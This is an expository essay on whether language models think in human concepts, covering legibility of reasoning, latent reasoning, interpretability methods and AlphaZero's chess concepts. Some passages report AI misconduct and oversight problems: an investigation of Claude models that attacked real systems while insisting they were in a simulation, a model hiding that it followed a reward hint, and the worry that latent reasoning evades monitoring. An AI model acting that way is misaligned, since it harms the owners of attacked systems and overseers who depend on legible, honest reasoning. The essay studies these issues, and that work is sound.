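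For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward based on the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the language of the reasoning more consistent, but they reported that it slightly reduced performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) found a larger drop in a different experiment, where forcing a model to reason in one language lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points.

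There are simpler explanations for these losses in performance than that the models think in a way no single human language allows. Many bilingual people count in their first language while talking in their second, and would make more mistakes if they had to count in their second. A model may likewise have learned some methods mostly from Chinese texts and others mostly from English ones. Forcing it to avoid words it would otherwise choose might also disrupt its reasoning, whatever those words meant. Every word in the mixed text belongs to a human language, and a reader of both languages could follow much of it.

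In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 models and found that many of those trained to reason, though not the Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, and then gave a clear answer. The passages became less readable on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts apparently helped. But when a model attempted the same question several times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed.

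The unreadable passages might contain a private shorthand, or they might help as the rows of dots did, by letting the network do more computation. Some might be left over from training and serve no purpose. They might also express non-human concepts, but a passage nobody can read is poor evidence of that, because nobody can say which distinction it expresses.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in its reasoning where their usual meanings did not fit. As with the companion who called a ketch a yawl, o3 may have been misusing these words or may have given them new meanings. If "disclaim" led to the same kind of next step each time, a new meaning would be more likely, but that meaning might still be a concept people already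 have, such as "set this option aside".

### Reasoning in internal states

A model does not have to put its intermediate steps into words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a model uses its final internal state to choose a token, and that token becomes the next input. With Coconut, the internal state becomes the next input, and the model can repeat this several times before it writes anything.

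An internal state can carry much more information than a token. A model that chooses from 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits with each one, because 2^17 is about 131,000. An internal state can hold tens of thousands of bits, although the network will not use all of them.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, to reason in words and then replaced the written steps with internal ones a few at a time. The resulting model solved 97.0% of invented logic puzzles that required searching through a web of relations, while a version that wrote out its steps solved 77.5%. On school mathematics problems, it did worse than that version, solving 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

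The advantage on the puzzles may come from keeping several possibilities open. Writing down the next step requires choosing one, but an internal state can represent several at once. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical version of this idea in *Reasoning by Superposition*. The task is to determine whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. If D is the largest number of links on any shortest route, a two-layer language model can solve the problem in D internal steps. For a model of fixed depth that writes its steps, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. With 100 points and a D of 5, that is 5 internal steps compared with on the order of 10,000 written ones, though someone may yet find a faster method that uses written steps.

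A model that reasons in internal states may still use human concepts, even though someone who reads only the output cannot see that reasoning. In one of Hao's examples, the question is how far a man runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When the researchers converted the first internal step into its most probable tokens, they found 180 and 9, the results of 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. A person might start with either calculation. This conversion is a simple way to read internal activity, and it may fail when a state corresponds to no word.

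Later systems are larger and use a different design. Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its internal activity through the same block of layers repeatedly before it chooses each token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used this kind of design, called a looped Transformer, in GPT-6 Astra. Several AI safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

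Looping weakens one reason to expect written reasoning to be informative. If a model needs to write down its steps to solve a problem, the text has to contain at least some of its reasoning. Looping lets a model take more steps between tokens, so fewer problems will require it to write them down.

### What written reasoning reveals

An unfaithful argument, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, can still be sound. If every step of a model's proof follows from the last, the theorem is true however the network arrived at it. Someone who only needs to know that 36 + 59 is 95 can check the written schoolbook working and ignore what happened inside the model.

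The actual cause matters more when the reader wants to predict what the model will do next. Suppose the bank's system writes that Lucie is high risk because she has missed two payments. She may have missed them, and that may be a good reason, but if her postcode determined the answer, the system will rate her neighbours high risk too, even if they have never missed a payment. The bank could check by changing one detail at a time and seeing whether the answer changes, as researchers do when they insert mistakes into a chain of thought.

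Such tests also indicate how far a model's reasoning depends on human concepts. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out its steps, and changing the ordinary English meaning of a step changes the answer to match, the model is using at least some of the distinctions that the words express. This is better evidence than fluent reasoning alone. But the model produces each word by a full pass through its network, and it may use methods there, like the remainders in Llama's sums, that don't appear in the written steps.

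## Whether models' inner representations can be put into words

Since a model's written steps can leave out the methods it uses, researchers also study its internal activity directly, which is called interpretability. This work would be much easier if the model's concepts were ours, because researchers would already have the words and would only have to match them to patterns of activity. The bank could then check whether a pattern for missed payments or one for postcodes had led its system to rate Lucie as high risk. If some of the model's concepts are non-human, the pattern that determines her rating might have no label, or a label that almost fits and misleads the bank.

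### Probes trained on human categories

Researchers who use a probe have to choose a category in advance, such as cats, and train the probe on examples with and without cats. The probe usually multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input as a cat if the total is high enough. The weights define a direction in the network's activity.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to read from the network's activity which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the activity for a square from the "black piece" pattern to the "white piece" pattern, the network made moves that suited a white piece, so it was using this information.

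A probe's accuracy shows how well the activity separates two categories, not how much of the activity the researchers have explained. A layer of 4,096 numbers can vary in 4,096 independent directions, and a probe for a single yes-or-no distinction reads only one. Even a hundred successful probes would leave most of the layer unexamined. Researchers also need correct answers to train a probe. These are easy to get for an Othello board, but Chalmers notes that they are much harder to get in realistic settings. Researchers can't supply them at all for a category nobody has thought of.

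### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds patterns in another network's activity without needing categories in advance. It is a small network that learns to reproduce that activity after passing it through a middle layer with a very large number of units, only a few of which can be active at once. This limit tends to make each unit specialise in one recurring pattern. Researchers then try to label each unit by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

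The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Chalmers reports that there were units for Rwanda, Rosalind Franklin and the Golden Gate Bridge, and that Claude talked obsessively about the bridge when the researchers amplified the unit for it. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Some expected concepts were missing, and only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs, for example, had their own unit.

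So more than half of the units had no convincing label. Some units are active far more often and more strongly than others, so this doesn't mean that more than half of the model's activity was unexplained. The labels can also be too simple. For example, other bridges can activate the Golden Gate unit. Another unit, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters someone, but as Chalmers points out, a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the label may describe what the model is doing rather than a concept it is using.

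A unit with a good label may also have little effect on what the network computes. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages, in which this was true of some units that tracked recognisable features of the input. The results also depended a good deal on how the researchers trained the autoencoder, so a different autoencoder might divide the same network's activity differently.

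### Turning activity into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs instead of short labels. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives the activity from one layer and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reproduce the activity from the description alone. Nobody knows what the activity encodes, so the researchers cannot check the description directly. As Anthropic explains, they instead count a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activity from it, and they train the first copy to write better ones.

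They score the method by the share of variation it explains:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

If the average squared distance is 10 between the activity and its mean, and 3 between the activity and its reconstruction, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0.

At first, the copy that wrote descriptions produced nonsense because it had never received activity in this form. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the text the model had been reading. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, leaving 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Some of this gap may be due to limited training, since the score kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

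The descriptions can identify activity that affects what a model writes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the rhyme with "rabbit". A description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese. They had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions back into activity, then added the difference between the two to the model's own activity. After this change, the model's most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

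A high score does not guarantee that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which sentences about dogs stood for activity about cakes. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information does not seem to depend on the exact wording. However, the translation test cannot rule out a code that used dogs for cakes, because such a code would still work in French.

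Comparing the descriptions with the text the model was reading gives better evidence against such a code. The descriptions often invented details, such as a source that a passage about Korean historical records did not mention. But they were right about general themes more often than about details, and even their false claims were usually related to the passage. Deleting true claims also made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did, although this varied a lot between passages. The descriptions therefore give information about the subject of the activity, but any single statement in them could be wrong.

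### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens picks out the patterns that are positioned to influence what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to the activity in a middle layer alters the activity in the last layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They measure these effects and average them over many positions in 1,000 passages:

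J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activity in the middle layer and h_final is the activity in the last layer. The averaging separates a general tendency to make the model say a word from an effect that occurs in only one passage. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step. This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the state makes the model more likely, on average, to write now or later.

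The list often includes words the model is not about to write. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it copied the sentence, "orange" topped the list in several layers. The lists were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

Each token has its own direction in the activity. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, can reproduce. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer, but it strongly influenced what the model reported. In one experiment, the model thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split a concept's representation into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. When they swapped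 one concept for another using only the part inside the J-space, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest, adjusted to the same strength.

The remaining 90% or more of the activity may still involve human concepts. The experiment used concepts that people have words for, and most of the representation of even these concepts was outside the J-space. The basic lens also misses concepts whose names take more than one token. A model can also use a familiar distinction without preparing to name it. A model asked to continue a passage about the past used the right tense, although "past" did not appear on the lens's list. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. Anthropic reports that Claude still conversed normally when researchers prevented it from using its J-space, but lost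 its more complex abilities. Much of the remaining activity may therefore serve tasks such as applying grammar, which people also do without thinking of the names of the rules.

The figures for the two methods do not conflict, because natural language autoencoders can use several paragraphs and a whole network to interpret those paragraphs, while the J-space allows only a short list of tokens. How much of a model's activity people can put into words therefore depends partly on how many words the method allows.

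### Whether researchers find what they look for

A network could organise its activity in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep reporting familiar concepts such as sentiment, refusal and truth. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question of why nobody has found aliens in such a large universe. They object that these methods may find mostly familiar concepts because researchers search for them. Probes need labelled examples, and a method called Network Dissection compares a network's units with a fixed list of visual categories, such as objects, textures and colours. Even when a method starts without categories, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can label the results.

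This objection applies fully to probes but less to sparse autoencoders, which produce units that nobody can label. Researchers may pay those units less attention, though. Natural language autoencoders have to describe every state in words, so they will describe an unfamiliar pattern in the nearest familiar terms. The basic Jacobian lens can only list existing tokens.

But the objection is not evidence that non-human concepts exist. A method that looks only for known human concepts will report only those, whether or not the model has others.

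Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for stable patterns first and interpreting them later. They treat a pattern as a candidate non-human concept if it recurs across contexts, if changing it affects what the model does, and if attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable results even though the pattern is stable. A similar approach already works for animal sounds, where a program called TweetyBERT learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from recordings, without labels from people.

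Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical candidates for a pattern that meets all three. One, the "syntactic braid", would track a relationship among clause depth, word position, punctuation and text length that matches no category in grammar. Another, the "branching form", would be active while a model had not yet settled on one of several possible continuations, but would not correspond to uncertainty as people understand it.

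The Golden Gate unit seems to meet the first two criteria, but it fails the third because people can say roughly what it responds to. A unit wouldn't meet the third just because it has no label, since perhaps nobody has tried very hard to label it. For unstable descriptions to count, researchers would have to show that they were much less stable than descriptions of familiar concepts, because natural language autoencoders produce varying, made-up details even when the text is about something as familiar as Korean history. A pattern could also meet the criterion today and fail it once methods improve. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a pattern with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

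### What an unlabelled pattern could be

Activity that the methods leave unlabelled could be noise, a combination of familiar concepts or a new concept. For example, if the bank's engineers find an unlabelled pattern that is active for Lucie and 200 other applicants, it could be any of these.

If the pattern is noise, it will probably not recur for similar applicants in new data, and changing it will affect the system's decisions no more than a random change of the same size. Pierucci and colleagues warn that setting a pattern to zero does not necessarily remove what it represents, so the engineers may do better to give it a value typical of comparable applicants. Even then, the lack of an effect would not prove that the pattern was noise, because another part of the network might be serving the same function.

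If the pattern has an effect, the engineers can look for familiar concepts that explain the pattern. For example, it might be active for applicants who have recently moved house and spend a lot abroad. The engineers could work out this rule from half of the applicants and test it on the other half. They could then check whether activating the patterns for moving house and spending abroad together has the same effect as activating the unlabelled pattern.

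A verbal explanation of a pattern has to be reasonably short. The Jacobian lens has more directions than a layer has numbers, so a long enough combination might reproduce almost any pattern, including noise. A combination of 3,000 concepts may therefore just be another way of writing down the numbers, whereas a combination of three explains the pattern if it correctly predicts new cases.

If no short combination works, the engineers could test whether people can learn from examples to sort new applicants correctly. If everyone failed after long practice, the case for a non-human concept would be stronger, but the pattern might still be a long list of special cases rather than a single distinction.

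### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and expect that even concepts that look the same would differ on closer inspection. They also doubt that these differences will disappear as models grow, because machines that surpass people at a task may understand it in ways that people do not.

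Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI found in 2017 and named for tracking whether a text was positive or negative. They would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with the M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They think a new name makes researchers less likely to assume that they have found a human concept. To be useful, the name should also be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, and a word like "thing" conveys very little.

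Their method teaches a model a new word without changing the rest of the model. The researchers add a new word w to the model's vocabulary, give it its own starting list of numbers, called an embedding and written E_w, and write prompts that contain the word. For each prompt x, they supply a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. An algorithm then finds

the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

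where L is lower when the model favours the preferred answer more strongly. Only the numbers in E_w change, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

Hewitt and colleagues first used this method to teach the open model Gemma to write longer answers. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words", and trained the new word on answers that did and did not meet the limit. In the test, Gemma never met the length limits when the requests used "ensure", but met them much more often when they used the new word.

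A second new word was meant to make answers more varied. In training, the prompt used the word to ask for, for example, a third answer to a question. The preferred answer was a new one that a stronger model had written after seeing its earlier answers, and the rejected answer was the previous one. To test the word, the researchers had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has about a 69% chance of hitting the right number within 10 guesses (1 − (8/9)^10). Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even after 100 guesses. With the word, its guesses were much more varied and its chances were much better.

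Length and variety are human concepts, so these two experiments taught the model something people already understood. The third experiment used a new word, good_M, which was meant to capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. When asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" one, it refused, claiming the recipe might be unsafe. In a larger test, Gemma gave its "extremely good_M" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good_M" answers 3.2. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma tended to give almost every answer a 4.

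This shows that a model can learn a word for one of its own standards and use it with ordinary words such as "extremely" and "not". It does not show that the standard is non-human, since people can understand a preference for effusive recipes over refusals. The researchers could also find answers that differed in the right respect by prompting Gemma for scores. For a concept that nobody had identified, they would first have to find a pattern and then collect answers with and without it.

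Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept by combining existing words. But they argue that people still need new words, because long descriptions get in the way of communication. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This is a good reason to coin words, but it makes Hewitt and colleagues' claim weaker than their paper's title suggests. If existing words can describe every machine concept, people could understand those concepts with the vocabulary they have, though less conveniently. A new word such as "gloobish" also doesn't provide understanding by itself, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. New words are most likely to help with concepts just beyond what people already know, which they can learn with some guidance.

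### Reading beliefs as well as concepts

Even a complete set of labels would not show what a model takes to be true. Chalmers distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the propositions it represents. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude to a proposition also matters, since expecting a war is very different from aiming to start one. In the bank's system, patterns for Lucie and for missed payments could be active because the system predicts that she will miss payments, or because it is working out what would happen if she did.

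Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record that it has the goal of winning and that it gives winning an 80% probability if it moves its queen to a certain square. He expects this to take decades. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes "it is raining" arguably also believes "it is raining or Paris is in Peru", along with endless other claims of this kind. The log could instead record only the judgements that are currently active.

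Some existing methods partly succeed in putting a model's inner representations into words. Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries and a third to find which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the change was fragile. When given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", although we would expect that answer from someone who believed the tower was there.

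Natural language autoencoders, which came after Chalmers's paper, produce whole sentences and so come closer to a thought log. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added a note saying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activity did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the model's activity to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the descriptions had captured something like a belief about the reward. But the descriptions often contain made-up details, so a log made this way would need checking.

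Chalmers argues that researchers can log a language model's goals and representations without deciding whether it has a mind, because they can use broader notions of goals and representations that apply even to a thermostat. This is his reply to the possible objection that a model has no beliefs to log. He also accepts that what a system's states are about may depend on its surroundings, as Putnam argued for "water". If so, researchers could not tell from internal activity alone which liquid the model was thinking about, but they could often write "the clear liquid around here" in the log without losing much. Chalmers thinks researchers might need a new notation for a proposition that neither the system's language nor ours could express, and might still capture it only imperfectly.

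It can be hard to identify a model's beliefs even when they involve only concepts people already have. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2026 investigation into Claude models that attacked real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. Analysis of the models' internal activity gave weak evidence that some of their statements were more confident than their internal states, or inconsistent with them. The investigators could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation or on the real internet.

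## Whether inheriting human concepts is a limit or a benefit

People can describe more of a model's activity in words if its concepts are human, but some researchers think that learning from people also holds AI back. Human concepts might limit how well a system performs or what it can discover, and a system can face one limit without the other. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that early chess engines relied on human knowledge and got their superhuman strength from examining far more possible moves than a person could. Such an engine can beat the people whose knowledge it uses without any new concept of what makes a position good. Human concepts could also make a system easier to direct and trust, even if they made it slower or less inventive.

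### The case for a limit

Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people has made AI competent at a huge range of tasks. But they doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman at many of them, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are not yet in the human data. They want systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

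Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium of thought. A model that writes tokens and reads them back can in principle carry out any algorithm, but they think more efficient methods surely exist, perhaps using the system's own symbols or continuous quantities. This argument is more about speed than about what a system can compute. People can do any multiplication in Roman numerals, but it is much easier in decimal. A large enough difference in speed would still make some problems impractical to solve. In experiments, Coconut did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles but worse on school mathematics, which suggests that the best medium depends on the task.

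Imitation can also pass on mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine training a system on the human reasoning of different periods. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. But people started with those ideas too, and got beyond them by experimenting and describing the results in the language they had inherited. Physicists after Newton kept the word "mass" and changed what they inferred from it. The example supports letting a system test its ideas, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but gives little reason to think that a system can't outgrow the concepts it starts with.

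The people who rate a model's answers during training impose a different limit. If they judge a plan before anyone has tried it, the model cannot learn a strategy that they undervalue. Silver and Sutton would rather have a cake rated by someone who has eaten it than by an expert who has only read the recipe. This would limit even a system with nonhuman concepts, because the raters would mark down its unfamiliar ideas.

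Learning from experience also has drawbacks. At a 2025 discussion that Harris describes, the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said that it works well when trials are quick and almost free, as in the board game Go, but that physical experiments take time and money. He also doubted that an AI starting from scratch could easily replace the theories of particle physics, since these already predict some quantities to several decimal places. A learner that inherits concepts does not have to repeat the trials that produced them. Silver and Sutton themselves write that earlier systems mastered Go and poker through trial and error but could not move on to open-ended problems, whereas systems trained on human data could handle many kinds of tasks.

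### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes could still find many human chess concepts in its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had a rating 75 points higher, enough to expect 0.68 points per game against the weaker one, so knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training probably mattered in these positions. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along inferior ones. They then searched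 for a direction in the activity, a list of numbers v, that could explain the preference:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation, z⁻ is the activity along an inferior one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small removes irrelevant detail. If the plan was to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

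Many of the directions found in this way represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether they could teach each concept to a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This test removed 97.6% of the directions.

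The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity for AlphaZero's games than from the activity for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters. At one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games produced activity that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the positions were about equally varied.

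This test of novelty is indirect because both sets of activity came from AlphaZero's network. It shows that positions from human games bring out the concept less well, but a player might know a plan that rarely comes up in recorded games.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

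| Grandmaster | Correct before instruction | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and the last player solved only one more puzzle than before. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Some of the student networks studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but none of the grandmasters did, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style more than any particular concept.

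In a puzzle that illustrates one concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, and in one continuation White could exploit this by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues say that provoking a pawn like this is a familiar idea, but that planning for the queen sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before instruction and two of four new ones afterwards. For another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before instruction but missed AlphaZero's move in a later one.

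The study is some evidence that a system can form non-human concepts without human data and that people can learn some of them. However, Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined known ones, such as space and the safety of the king, in ways that went against traditional advice. These concepts are closer to mermaids than to the data-mining system's unnamed factor. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes them as "machine-unique knowledge". The researchers selected concepts that a network could learn from examples, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that are hard to teach.

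The results also don't show that human examples would have prevented the discoveries. AlphaGo, an earlier program, learned Go first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. A later version that used no human games was much stronger, so the human examples may have made AlphaGo somewhat weaker, but they did not confine it to moves that people would make.

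### Mathematics in human notation

By late 2026, models trained on human text had answered many questions that the people who wrote it could not, which is evidence that human concepts do not set a tight limit. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, including a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Each came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, but OpenAI attributed the arguments to the model.

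In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many of the results had Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

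Some of the most striking claims were among the least certain. The October collection included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reported that nobody had yet verified this proof and quoted a number theorist who was unsure whether anyone understood it. The summary also describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic said he obtained with Claude. It calls the proof "supposed" but cites a newspaper report that researchers had verified it. OpenAI also claimed a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI was withholding it while five physicists decided what to do with it.

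The ten results from August, with their Lean proofs, make a tight limit on performance implausible. They also show that an answer nobody knew can be stated in concepts that mathematicians already had. Mathematical notation also lets people go beyond the concepts they started with. They can define a new kind of object in terms of old ones, prove things about it and name it if it turns out to be useful. A model that began with only human concepts could build new ones in the same way.

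It is less clear how often the models have done so. Scientific American reported that the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the later paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". 72news.ru reported that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described the supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as largely a victory for human mathematics because it relied on structures that people had built. These judgements are compatible with superhuman performance, since a model trained on far more papers than anyone has read, and able to keep trying combinations without tiring, could solve many open problems without a new concept.

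The failures might be more informative. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so it apparently failed on most. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved ones. If mathematicians later solved them mainly by introducing new concepts, that would be some evidence of a limit on discovery. If they instead used longer versions of familiar arguments, the model may only have needed more time.

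The results also don't refute Silver and Sutton, whose claim is about imitation on its own. The successes may depend partly on post-training with checkable tasks, which provides the kind of feedback Silver and Sutton recommend.

Some of the October papers were very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one straight in the bin. Bad writing would also make a paper hard to read, so the difficulty does not show that the model was using concepts people lack. OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

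### Why instructions need shared concepts

The main benefit of human concepts is that people can use them to give instructions, such as the rule against injuring people. Even a system that learns from experience needs to share concepts with its users. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask for help getting fitter and the system could turn this into a goal based on heart rate, sleep and steps. But a drug can lower someone's resting heart rate without making them fitter, so the system needs something close to the user's concept of fitness to choose and correct its measurements.

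*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that infer what people want by watching them. Suppose someone who doesn't know about bike lanes stands in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. The usual method similarly assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of their situation, and looks for the preferences that best explain their actions. Rane and colleagues instead infer a person's preferences together with the person's own, perhaps simplified, picture of the situation.

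They also give an upper bound on how much difference this can make to the observer's later performance:

difference in performance ≤ γ × R × D ÷ (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward for one step, γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and D measures how far the person's expectations about an action's results are from the facts. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the total reward can't exceed 10, but the bound on the difference is 9 even when D is only 0.1. This is a worst case, and most mismatches would make a smaller difference.

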